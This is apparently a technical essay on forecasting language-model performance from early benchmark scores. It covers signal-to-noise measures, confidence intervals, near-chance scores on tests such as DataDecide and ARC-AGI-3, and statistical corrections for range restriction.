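Heineman and colleagues measured signal and noise for 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They define signal as the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a single model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean.

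The data cover 465 models according to the text, though the abstract gives 375. They include 225 small models from *DataDecide*, 27 models for fitting and testing scaling laws, 73 open models from other developers, and 120 late checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The other 20 came from repeated training of a 1-billion-parameter model, ten with different random starts and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy from checkpoint to checkpoint were also noisy across these repeated runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. (R², the squared correlation, is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.) Developers can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from the variation between checkpoints, without extra training runs.

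The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy when Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. It therefore accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, although an appendix table gives 57%. They tried about 20 measures of spread and kept the one that predicted decision accuracy best, which tends to inflate the correlation, but the choice mattered little because the ordinary SD divided by the mean did almost as well.

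A scaling law forecasts the score of one large model, so its error depends on noise but not on the spread between models. Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of smaller ones. Noise in the large model's scores over its last 30 checkpoints accounted for 43% of the variation in prediction error between benchmarks. If a model's score moves by two points between checkpoints, no forecast can reliably come closer than that to the final checkpoint's score.

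They then tried three ways of improving the ratio:

- **Dropping noisy subtasks.** The 16 subtasks of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the best ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. For AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, six subtasks gave a gain of 5 points.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** This raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, and reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.
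- **Scoring probabilities instead of answers.** Bits-per-byte measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It raised decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks and lowered scaling-law error on 73%. For the 30-benchmark average, decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. On MBPP, a programming test, it rose from 68.3% to 95.3%.

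Decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same measure, so the 95.3% for bits-per-byte is how well small models predict the large models' ranking in bits-per-byte, not their ranking by how often their programs work. A developer who drops subtasks should also check the shorter test on models that weren't used to choose it.

Adding questions made scores less noisy, but most of the benefit came within the first 1,000 or so. Scores from 300 questions in ARC Easy, a science test, were less noisy than scores from all of AutoBencher's roughly 30,000. Extra questions cannot remove real fluctuations in a model's performance from one checkpoint to the next.

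Wang objects to using variation between training runs as the measure of noise, because repeated tests on the same questions leave out question noise, the error that comes from which questions are on the test. Heineman and colleagues respond to the opposite approach, measuring only statistical noise, by pointing out that some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, have little of it but fluctuate a lot during training. Leaving out question noise does little harm in their own work, because the small and large models answer the same questions, so an unrepresentative set affects both. A forecaster predicting results on a different test or in real work also has to include question noise.

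### Noise from having few models

Even perfectly reliable scores give an uncertain correlation when there are few candidates. The usual way to compute a confidence interval converts r into a quantity whose errors follow a bell curve more closely:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The SD of the error in z is about 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of candidates. Suppose 15 models have a correlation of 0.29, the value in the running example after selecting the top 10% by early score. Then z is 0.299 and the SD is 1 / √12 = 0.289. The 95% interval for z is 0.299 ± 1.96 × 0.289, or −0.267 to 0.864. Converting back to a correlation gives an interval of −0.26 to 0.70.

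| Number of models | 95% interval around r = 0.29 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.26 to 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

With 15 models, the data are compatible with both a useless test and one as good as the running example's in the full population. Excluding a correlation of zero takes about 47 models. Among the 136 qualified pilots, the stanine had a correlation of 0.18, and the same method gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.34. That whole interval is far below the 0.64 in the full group, so chance cannot explain the fall.

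The method treats candidates as independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. This means 15 models from three families provide less information than 15 unrelated ones, so the interval should be wider than the one the method gives. Repeating the test on the same 15 models makes each score more reliable but doesn't fix this.

### Deciding what to buy

To tell a noisy test from a narrow range, an analyst needs the SD between repeats of one candidate, the SD between candidates in the group, and, if possible, the SD between candidates in the full population. The repeats should vary whatever will change between the early score and the later outcome, so if the outcome will involve new questions, the repeats need new questions too. The reliability in the group is 1 minus the squared ratio of the first SD to the second, provided that selection did not act on these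 scores.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, reports most of the figures needed to separate noise from a narrow range. Ten models scored between 0.603 and 0.813, and a model's score had an average SD of 0.0126 over five repeats. If the ten scores were evenly spaced, their SD would be about 0.07 and the reliability across repeats would be about 0.97. In a group of models with an SD of only 0.018, the same noise would make up half the variance. *HEPToolBench 1.2* accordingly does not rank models that differ by only one or two passes. The repeats all used the same 28 tasks, so the 0.97 does not measure how well the ranking would hold up on other tasks.

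Two results from Heineman and colleagues show that a low signal-to-noise ratio can have opposite causes. Each benchmark below has a low ratio in one setting and a much higher one in the other. The sizes refer to models trained with about as much compute as an OLMo 2 model of that size.

| Benchmark and model size | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.119 | 0.014 | 8.7 |
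| SocialIQA, 32 billion | 0.026 | 0.013 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH 500, 1.5 billion | 0.491 | 0.539 | 0.9 |
| Minerva MATH 500, 7 billion | 0.748 | 0.168 | 4.5 |

On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the noise hardly changed, but the spread between models fell by almost four fifths. The larger models have a narrow range. On Minerva MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller models differ widely, but their scores fluctuate even more. There the test is noisy. The comparison with a wider population makes the difference visible:

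| Noise compared with the spread in the group | Noise compared with the spread in the full population | Diagnosis | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Noisy test | More questions, answers or seeds |
| Large | Small | Narrow range | A wider range of candidates |
| Small | Small | Neither noise in the test nor lack of spread relative to it | More candidates, a better measure of the outcome, or another test |

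If the test is noisy, the repeats also show how best to reduce the noise. Suppose answer noise has a variance of 4 units and question noise has a variance of 1, for a total of 5. Collecting four answers to each question reduces the total to 2. Asking four times as many questions once each reduces it to 1.25 with the same number of answers, but requires writing new questions. If most of the noise comes from training seeds, neither approach will help much, and the developer needs more training runs.

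When the range is narrow, the right remedy depends on the decision being made. Testing weaker models as well will show whether the early test works at all, and in the running example would bring the correlation back to 0.6. It won't help a forecaster who has to choose among strong models of nearly equal ability. In the group where reliability fell to 0.2, restoring it to 0.8 would take 16 times as much testing and would raise the correlation only from 0.10 to 0.20. Even a perfectly reliable version of the test would put 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 53% now, so the effort would probably be better spent on a test of something else.

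## Reading early scores that sit near chance

When a test is too hard for every candidate, scores bunch near chance and hardly correlate with later performance, even if the candidates differ in ability. An analyst could then reject the test as irrelevant when it is just too hard.

### Chance level, poor separation and zero correlation

A model is at chance level if its average score over endless repetitions of the test would be no better than guessing. An analyst can check this for one model without data from other models. On 200 four-option questions, guessing gives an average of 25% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so any score up to about 31% is compatible with guessing.

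A test can fail to separate models even when all of them are above chance. Suppose two models would get 26% and 28% in the long run, and each answers its own random sample of 200 questions. The SD of the difference between their scores is

√((0.26 × 0.74 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 200) = 0.044

or 4.4 points, which is more than twice the true gap. Counting a tie as half a win, the better model comes out ahead about 67% of the time. With 2,000 questions each, the SD falls to 1.4 points and the better model comes out ahead about 92% of the time.

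Guessing causes much of the difficulty in reading scores near chance. On four-option questions, a model that can answer a share k of them and guesses the rest scores 25% + 75% × k. A model with a true score of 28% can therefore answer 4% of the questions without guessing, and one with a true score of 26% can answer about 1.3%, a third as many. If the questions were open-ended and each model got right only those it could answer without guessing, a 200-question test would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time.

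The correlation between early scores and later outcomes across a group of models is expected to be near zero when every model scores at chance, because the differences between their scores are then luck. But it can also be near zero among models that score anywhere from 40% to 90%, if the test measures something that does not matter for the outcome. Even when every model is at chance on a test, another measure taken from the same models on the same questions may still predict the outcome well.

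| Finding | How to check it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is at chance | Compare its score with the guessing rate, allowing for noise | Easier questions, or a measure that gives partial credit |
| The test does not separate the models | Compare the gaps between models with the noise between repeats | More questions, or a less noisy measure |
| The score does not predict the outcome | Compare scores with later outcomes among models that are well above chance and differ widely | A different test |

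### What pass/fail scoring hides

Many benchmarks give no credit for a partly right answer. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model has the same probability of getting each step right, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

| Probability of getting each step right | Probability of getting the whole answer right | Expected number solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
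| 70% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 90% | 35% | 174 |

Both improvements add 20 points per step, but a developer who counts solved problems would see almost no change from the first and a breakthrough from the second.

Researchers disagree about how many apparent breakthroughs have this explanation. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues (2022) for the view that reasoning is "emergent", appearing only in sufficiently large models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) for the reply that the sudden jumps come from discontinuous measures such as accuracy. Work from 2025 and 2026 has turned to the more practical question of whether a smoother measure, taken from models too small to solve the problems, can show which training choices will produce the best large model.

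The natural candidate is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, but there are several ways to use it. Suppose a developer trains one small model on text collection A and another on collection B, then gives both the same multiple-choice question with four answers. Each model assigns a probability to each answer and chooses the most probable one.

| | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
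| Probability of the correct answer | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.006, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.012, 0.006, 0.004 |
| Model's choice | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total probability of all four answers | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Correct answer's share of that total | 27% | 27% |
| Correct answer minus the most probable wrong one | −0.002 | −0.004 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy. B does better on the probability of the correct answer and the total probability, the two tie on the correct answer's share, and A does better on the margin in the last row. The other four measures are all continuous, so the developer can't choose between them on smoothness alone. Choosing requires an experiment in which someone trains the large models too.

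### DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 text collections and 14 model sizes. They stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. The later outcome was the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

The 80% decision accuracy of the 150-million-parameter models amounts to about 240 of the 300 possible pairs. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so each of these small runs took about 2% of the computation of a large one.

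The average combines benchmarks with very different results. On ARC Easy, the science test, small models predicted the ranking well with a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, decision accuracy stayed close to 50% until the early scores came from checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, was in between. More computation made no difference at first, but decision accuracy rose steadily beyond a certain point. A developer whose experiments all fell below that point would have concluded that HellaSwag scores did not predict anything, which was false for slightly larger experiments.

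Magnusson and colleagues then used the small models' probability measures, instead of their accuracy, to predict the large models' accuracy. At small scale, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability did at least as well as any other measure, and better on five of the ten benchmarks. The correct answer's share and the margin behaved much like accuracy, although they are continuous, possibly because all three depend on differences between the options, which very small models hardly distinguish. The total probability rises when a model has merely become familiar with the kind of text in the question, which Magnusson and colleagues suggest is why it works.

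If so, these measures partly capture how much relevant text a collection contains, and they should be less useful for choosing between collections that cover a subject equally well. They also lose their advantage as the small model approaches the size of the large one. When the small model's computation was within about a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy tended to predict better than they did, and their decision accuracy sometimes fell. Developers should therefore not expect one measure to be best at every scale.

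Magnusson and colleagues examined how noise and spread contributed to the differences between benchmarks. They measured noise in the 150-million-parameter models as the standard deviation across seeds, and spread as the standard deviation of the collections' average scores. MMLU was predictable because it had little noise, and ARC Easy was predictable because the collections' scores on it differed widely. Where scoring by the probability of the correct answer improved decision accuracy, it had often reduced the noise or widened the spread.

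The largest gains came on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, which were too hard for the small models. Decision accuracy was about chance when the early score was accuracy, and rose to about 80% when it was the probability of the correct answer. The 80% figure is for predicting the large models' ranking by ordinary accuracy, unlike Heineman and colleagues' 95.3% for MBPP, so it is more relevant to a developer who wants programs that work.

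The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, where decision accuracy stayed near 50%. It exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues ranked the large models, as well as the small ones, by the probability of the correct answer. This suggests that the large models were also near the floor. Koh and colleagues report that two models with 7 billion parameters solved only 10.5% and 8.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the large models in the Magnusson study, a seventh of that size, probably solved very few. Differences between them would then be mostly luck, which no early score can predict. An analyst who finds a correlation near zero should check for a floor under the later outcome as well as under the early score.

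### Small models that guess

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested more directly whether a small model scoring at chance can be informative about larger ones. They trained models of several sizes on ten sets of text, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four compiled by automatic selection methods. For each test, they correlated the small models' loss with the loss of 760-million-parameter models trained on the same text. Loss is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns higher probability to the text in the test.

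The correlation was high on most tests, even for models with 57 million parameters, which had used 1/175 as much computation as the large ones. On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, some of the small models scored at or below chance, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models, which always scored significantly above chance. The small models' accuracies alone would have given a forecaster almost no useful information, but ranking the ten sets of text by those models' losses gave nearly the right order.

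There are several reasons not to expect such high correlations in practice. With ten sets of text, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.98. Texts from single sources also differ from one another much more than the mixtures a developer would shortlist do, so the ten sets probably have an unusually wide range. The correlations are between losses at both sizes, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. They were also weaker for the smallest models (40 million parameters) on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of factual questions.

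Khaddaj and colleagues also used models of different sizes to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model, then measured the large model's performance on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Text selected using small models of every size tested gave much better results than randomly selected text. The benefit began to shrink when the small model used about a quarter of the large model's computation, although the two models' losses still correlated well at far greater differences in scale. A small model could therefore have losses that correlated well with the large model's and still be less useful for selecting text.

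### Scoring models on somebody else's solution

Reasoning problems are harder to use this way, because even a promising small model may give the correct answer a very low probability. Koh and colleagues followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training and found that its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was noisy and drifted downward. Larger models trained on the same text improved steadily, so extrapolating from the small model would have predicted the wrong direction.

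The rBridge method has a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each problem, then measures how low a probability the small model assigns to that reasoning, so the small model doesn't have to solve the problem. Benchmarks' official answers are often terse or oddly formatted, which is enough to make small models assign them low probability, while written-out reasoning is closer to ordinary text. rBridge also weights each word or symbol by the stronger model's confidence in it, which is meant to make line breaks count for little and essential steps count for more.

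Koh and colleagues tested a newer measure on the *DataDecide* collections, using models of 4 to 98 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1.2 billion. It reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, and the best older measure needed at least 100 times more computation to do equally well. At the smallest scale, ranking the collections by accuracy was no better than chance. These figures are averages over only two benchmarks, because Koh and colleagues excluded harder ones such as MATH500, which are too noisy at this scale.

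The study of harder problems used a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion, pairing the two at 15 points in training. The table gives the average R² over six benchmarks.

| Measure taken from the small model | Average R² with the large model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.19 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own solutions | 0.49 |
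| Loss on the stronger model's reasoning | 0.87 |
| rBridge, which adds the weights | 0.87 |

The probability of the correct answer did worse than accuracy, so replacing a discontinuous measure with a continuous one is not enough. Nearly all the improvement came from the text the models were scored on, and the weights added less than 0.01. The R² values probably overstate how useful rBridge would be for choosing between training options, because all 15 points come from one training run at each size. Both models improved during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will have a high R².

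A better test is whether the relationship holds for different training text. Koh and colleagues fitted it on one data set and used it to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The predictions ranked the two data sets correctly on all five benchmarks, but at least two of these rankings could be right by luck. On MATH500, the models solved 14 and 18 of the 500 problems (2.8% and 3.6%). On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, they scored 10.2% and 9.6%, about what guessing would give. The largest prediction error, almost 10 percentage points, was on CommonsenseQA, where both models scored well above chance.

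Patel and colleagues also score small models on written-out solutions, but replace rBridge's weighted loss with 80 measures, each combining one of ten statistics, such as how often the next word of the solution is among the model's five most probable guesses, with one of eight ways of weighting the words. On the *DataDecide* collections, the best measure reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 using models with 4 million parameters, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same decision accuracy.

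Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose among the 80 measures after seeing the results, which inflates the best measure's score. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much. They ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The best single measure had an average rank correlation with the models' accuracy of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, but 0.54 when they chose it on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The correlation for a combination of three measures fell from 0.88 to 0.78, and their best method, which uses all 80 measures, reached 0.81 on held-out benchmarks. Some of the models used for choosing were also in the test, so the held-out figures may still be too high for entirely new models.

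rBridge managed only 0.33 in the same experiment, and loss on ordinary web text 0.36. A measure that ranks training text well can therefore be poor at ranking finished models that differ in size, design and later training.

### Small targets and crossing curves

The high decision accuracies are all for small target models. The *DataDecide* models stop at about 1 billion parameters, and Khaddaj and colleagues' stop at 760 million. Koh and colleagues went up to 32 billion parameters, but with only one data set at that size. Patel and colleagues had no comparable set of models for hard reasoning tasks, so their result above 0.85 covers only relatively easy multiple-choice benchmarks. Nobody has shown that a 4-million-parameter model can rank training text for a frontier model.

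Rankings can also change with scale. If models trained on collection A are better at 150 million parameters but those trained on B improve faster, B may be ahead at 1 billion, and experiments at 150 million alone can't reveal this. Magnusson and colleagues infer from their 80% figure that such crossings matter relatively little over the range of sizes they tested, although the curves they observed cross often, and noise makes real crossings hard to identify. Their inference may not extend to frontier models, which are so much larger than theirs that the curves have much more room to cross.

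A scaling law fitted to several model sizes could in principle predict when two collections will swap rank. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions than ranking the collections at a single size with the same amount of computation. Fitting a curve requires reliable scores, and the smallest models' scores are the noisiest. Patel and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025) for the finding that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

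The paper's own method used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for a forecast from computation. But on OpenBookQA, a science test, the paper's method missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exact. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the curve based on loss was later wrong by 9 points.

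### The floor of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, reports that people can solve every game. Its April revision gives a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the test's release in March 2026, and scores of 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10% for the other three models listed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September with the Standard harness, software that gives every company's model the same minimal interface to the games.

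A model earns credit for each level it completes, but loses much of that credit if it takes more moves than people do. The credit is the square of the ratio of human moves to model moves. A model that takes five times as many moves as people gets 4% of the credit for the level, and ARC Prize stops models at about that point. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the game's total credit.

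Very different models can score 0.50%. One might complete the first level of all 55 games in the test but take 3.7 times as many moves as people, while another might match people on the first level of four games and score nothing on the other 51. The top two models were 0.10 points apart, which is less than a model earns by matching human efficiency on the first level of one game. The designers also accept that random moves will occasionally complete a first level. The order of the four models was therefore weak evidence about which was better, and even weaker evidence about which company would later do best.

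Changes over time were no easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, up from 0.20% for GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, down from 0.50% for Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Opus 5 scored 30.16% and GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Anyone who extrapolated the earlier changes would have wrongly expected Anthropic's models to fall behind.

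Some of the zeros also reflected how the models were connected to the games. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the other public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not generalise, and leaves them out of its official scores. It also concluded that the models could perceive the games well enough to play them, which was not clear from the zeros alone.

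The set-up still affected later scores. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and that OpenAI claimed a better result with a set-up that kept it. Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort ARC Prize selected. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving earlier reasoning. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the 99.9% may matter more to a forecaster interested in what Astra can do at work.

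ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to learn to solve the games but to need many more moves than people. Scores on such a test are likely to stay near zero while models' understanding improves, and then to rise steeply.

In March, a forecaster could have concluded from the scores that frontier models could not yet play these games efficiently through a minimal interface. The scores gave no basis for estimating how long this would last. That would require either a slope or a measure of how far below the floor the models were, and four scores between 0.10% and 0.50% provide neither.

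Other evidence was more useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a purpose-built learning program had already scored 12.58% on a preview version of the test, so the games were not beyond all machines. Recordings of play can also show partial progress. ARC Prize later read 160 recordings, along with the models' reasoning, to see how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got their scores.

An easier test would also have helped, since models can differ on it while they all score at the floor of a harder one. ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, consists of static puzzles. In ARC Prize's results up to November 2026, five models that scored between 50% and 62% on ARC-AGI-2 scored from 0.2% to 10% on ARC-AGI-3, while models above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 scored from 8% to 100%. The comparison is rough because the scores do not all seem to come from the same harness, but ARC-AGI-2 clearly separated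 models that were close to rising above the floor from models that were not.

Early scores on ARC-AGI-2 were also near zero. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists seven systems, the best of which scored 3.0% in May 2025, and advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful. That advice is sound for a single score, but the seven scores together were not pure noise. They correlated at 0.77 with the same systems' scores on the original ARC test, although with so few systems the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.96. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. One precedent is little to base a forecast on, but it was a reason not to read 0.50% on the next test as a sign that progress would be slow.

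## Correcting a correlation for range restriction

An analyst who knows how selection changed a group can often estimate the correlation in the full population. The estimate helps in deciding whether to keep an early test as a first screen. It is less useful for forecasting, because selecting a group on the early score does not bias the slope or the forecast error.

### Selection on the early score

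Thorndike calls this Case 2. With r for the correlation among the selected candidates, and U = 1/u for the SD of early scores in the full population divided by their SD in the group, the correction is

corrected r = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

The formula works because a cut on the early score leaves the slope and the SD of the forecast errors unchanged. In the running example, the slope among the top 10% by early score is 0.6 and the errors have an SD of 0.8. Early scores in the full population have an SD of 1, so they account for a variance of 0.6² × 1² = 0.36 in the later outcome, and the errors add 0.8² = 0.64. The total variance is 1, so the early score accounts for 36% of it and the correlation is √0.36 = 0.6.

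The formula gets there from r and U alone. To three digits, the correlation among the selected candidates is 0.295 and u is 0.411, which makes U 2.43:

0.295 × 2.43 / √(1 + 0.087 × 4.92) = 0.717 / 1.195 = 0.60

This calculation extends the line fitted to the selected candidates to candidates whose outcomes nobody saw. It gives the right answer if the relation is linear over the whole range, the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and the analyst knows the SD of early scores in the full population.

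Benchmarks often break the first condition. Suppose that strong models with early scores from 60% to 80% later score from 30% to 50% on a harder four-option multiple-choice test. A straight line through these scores predicts 10% for a model with an early score of 40%, although guessing would give 25%. The true relation must flatten below the selected group, so the formula overestimates the correlation in the full population. A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the strong models all score close to 100% on the later test, the slope among them is flatter than elsewhere, and the formula corrects too little.

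Dunbar and Linn simulated how much this matters. When the slope flattened at extreme scores and only the top 10% entered the data, even the formula that suited the selection underestimated the correlation by 0.124 on the z scale used earlier for confidence intervals. For a correlation near 0.6, that is an error of about 0.08. Narrower scatter at the extremes made the estimates too high by about 0.03. With half the candidates selected, the errors were at most 0.02 on the z scale, so correction is risky mainly when selection is severe.

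When an analyst also corrects for noise, the order of the corrections matters. Hunter and colleagues advise correcting first for noise in the later outcome, using the outcome's reliability in the selected group, and then for range restriction. An analyst who also wants the correlation with true ability should correct for noise in the early score last, using the score's reliability in the full population, because its reliability has no clear meaning in a group selected on that score.

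### The loss of precision

For 15 models with a correlation of 0.29, the 95% interval ran from −0.26 to 0.70. Applying the formula to both ends gives an interval of −0.55 to 0.92 around the corrected value of 0.60. The correction removes the bias but makes the interval about 50% wider, so it covers most of the possible range. The formula also leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so the correction cannot make an insignificant result significant.

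Dunbar and Linn give the loss of precision for samples of 100 selected candidates with a corrected correlation of 0.50. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples.

| Full SD divided by selected SD (U) | Correlation among the selected | Standard error before correction | Standard error after correction | Extra candidates needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
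| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 117 |
| 2.4 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.160 | 185 |
| 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 328 |

The running example has a U of 2.43, close to the third row, so an analyst would need almost three times as many selected candidates to estimate the corrected correlation as precisely as the uncorrected one. The full uncertainty is larger, because these figures don't include error in U, and an SD estimated from 15 candidates is typically off by about a fifth.

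### Using the wrong formula

Case 2 needs only a correlation and an SD ratio, so it is easy to apply to data that don't suit it. The table shows the result of applying it to each version of the running example, where the correlation in the full population is always 0.60.

| Top 10% chosen by | SD ratio of the early score (u) | Correlation among the selected | Correlation after Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
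| Early score | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Later outcome | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sum of both | 0.58 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Third measure | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

When the data contain only cases that later succeeded, early scores have kept most of their spread, so the formula corrects for only mild selection even when selection was severe. Selection on the sum of early and later scores is worse, because the formula enlarges a correlation that has the wrong sign. An analyst would conclude that high early scores predict low later capability in the full population too.

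The winners do have a formula of their own, which Thorndike calls Case 1. Selection on the outcome doesn't change how widely early scores vary among candidates with the same outcome. That scatter is enough to recover the correlation:

corrected r = √(1 − u² × (1 − r²))

With u at 0.837 and r at 0.295, this gives 0.60. The result is very sensitive to u. If chance in a small sample made u 0.70 or 0.95, the result would be 0.74 or 0.42, respectively. The formula cannot return a negative correlation, so the analyst has to know the sign already. Thorndike says that this situation rarely arose in the pilot program.

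For a third measure, the analyst has to put back the covariance that selection removed:

full covariance = selected covariance + (slope of X on Z) × (slope of Y on Z) × (variance of Z lost to selection)

Z is the measure used for selection. In the running example, the slopes of X and Y on Z are both 0.7 and selection removed 0.831 of the variance of Z, so the full covariance is 0.193 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.831 = 0.60. The same adjustment restores the variances of X and Y from 0.593 to 1, so the correlation is also 0.60. This correction is Thorndike's Case 3. It also works for selection on the sum of the early score and the later outcome, provided someone recorded the spread of that sum in the full population.

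The choice of formula matters less when the third measure correlates strongly with the early score and the cut is mild. In Dunbar and Linn's plot of selection on a third measure, that measure correlated 0.9 with the early score, and the correlation in the selected half was 0.414. Case 3 raised it to 0.590 and Case 2 to 0.540, while the true value was 0.60. Case 2's error is much larger when the top 10% are selected on a measure that correlates only 0.7 with the early score, as in the table.

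### Selection on several recorded measures

Selection often has more than one stage. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes two for American aircrew. A qualifying examination rejected between a quarter and a half of applicants, depending on the period, and the aptitude tests that followed eventually rejected about 70% of the remaining candidates. Applying Case 2 to the aptitude scores alone would ignore the first stage.

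The Pearson-Lawley method extends Case 3 to any number of selection measures. The analyst uses the selected group to estimate how the early score and the later outcome each depend on all the selection measures together. Selection does not change these relations or the covariance they leave unexplained. The analyst then adds back the covariance that the selection measures would produce with their full-population spreads and correlations.

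The method requires linear relations, constant scatter, and a complete list of the selection measures, with their SDs and correlations in the full population. Hunter and colleagues remark that such information is rarely available outside military testing, but a model developer could get it by running the same benchmarks on every candidate, promoting candidates according to those benchmarks, and keeping the scores of the rejected ones.

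Leaving out a selection measure usually makes the correction too small. In the simulations that Dunbar and Linn report, treating the early score as if it were the selection measure gave estimates that were too low in every condition, even those where uneven scatter alone would have made them too high.

### Selection on something nobody recorded

Employers hire people on interviews, references and impressions, and seldom record how they combined them. Hunter and colleagues developed a correction that doesn't require this selection measure. It relies on the fact that an employer who has never seen a test score cannot select on the errors in it. Selection therefore narrows the range of true ability but doesn't change the errors in the scores, so the SD ratio of observed scores understates how much the range of ability has shrunk.

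The group used earlier to show how a narrow range lowers reliability is a good example. Its early scores have half the SD of the full population's, their reliability in the full population is 0.8, and their correlation with the later outcome is about 0.10. Case 2 raises that to only 0.20. The method for indirect selection takes five steps:

1. Find the reliability in the group, which the earlier formula put at 0.2.
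2. Remove the noise in the early score from the correlation: 0.10 / √0.2 = 0.22.
3. Find the SD ratio of true scores. Their variance has fallen from 0.80 to 0.05, so the ratio is √(0.05/0.80) = 0.25.
4. Apply Case 2 to the 0.22 with this ratio, which gives 0.67.
5. Put the noise back, since a forecaster will use noisy scores: 0.67 × √0.8 = 0.60.

The method recovers the right answer, but in a group this narrow the result depends heavily on the reliability the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumed a full-population reliability of 0.78 instead of 0.80, the result would be 0.74, and at 0.82 it would be 0.49. Few benchmarks have a reliability known to within 0.02.

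The third step also provides a check on whether selection was indirect. Indirect selection cannot reduce the SD of observed scores below that of the noise, so u cannot fall below √(1 − reliability), which is 0.45 for a reliability of 0.8. A smaller u in a large sample means that selection acted on the noisy scores themselves. The top 10% by early score, with a u of 0.41, would correctly fail this check because they were selected on those scores.

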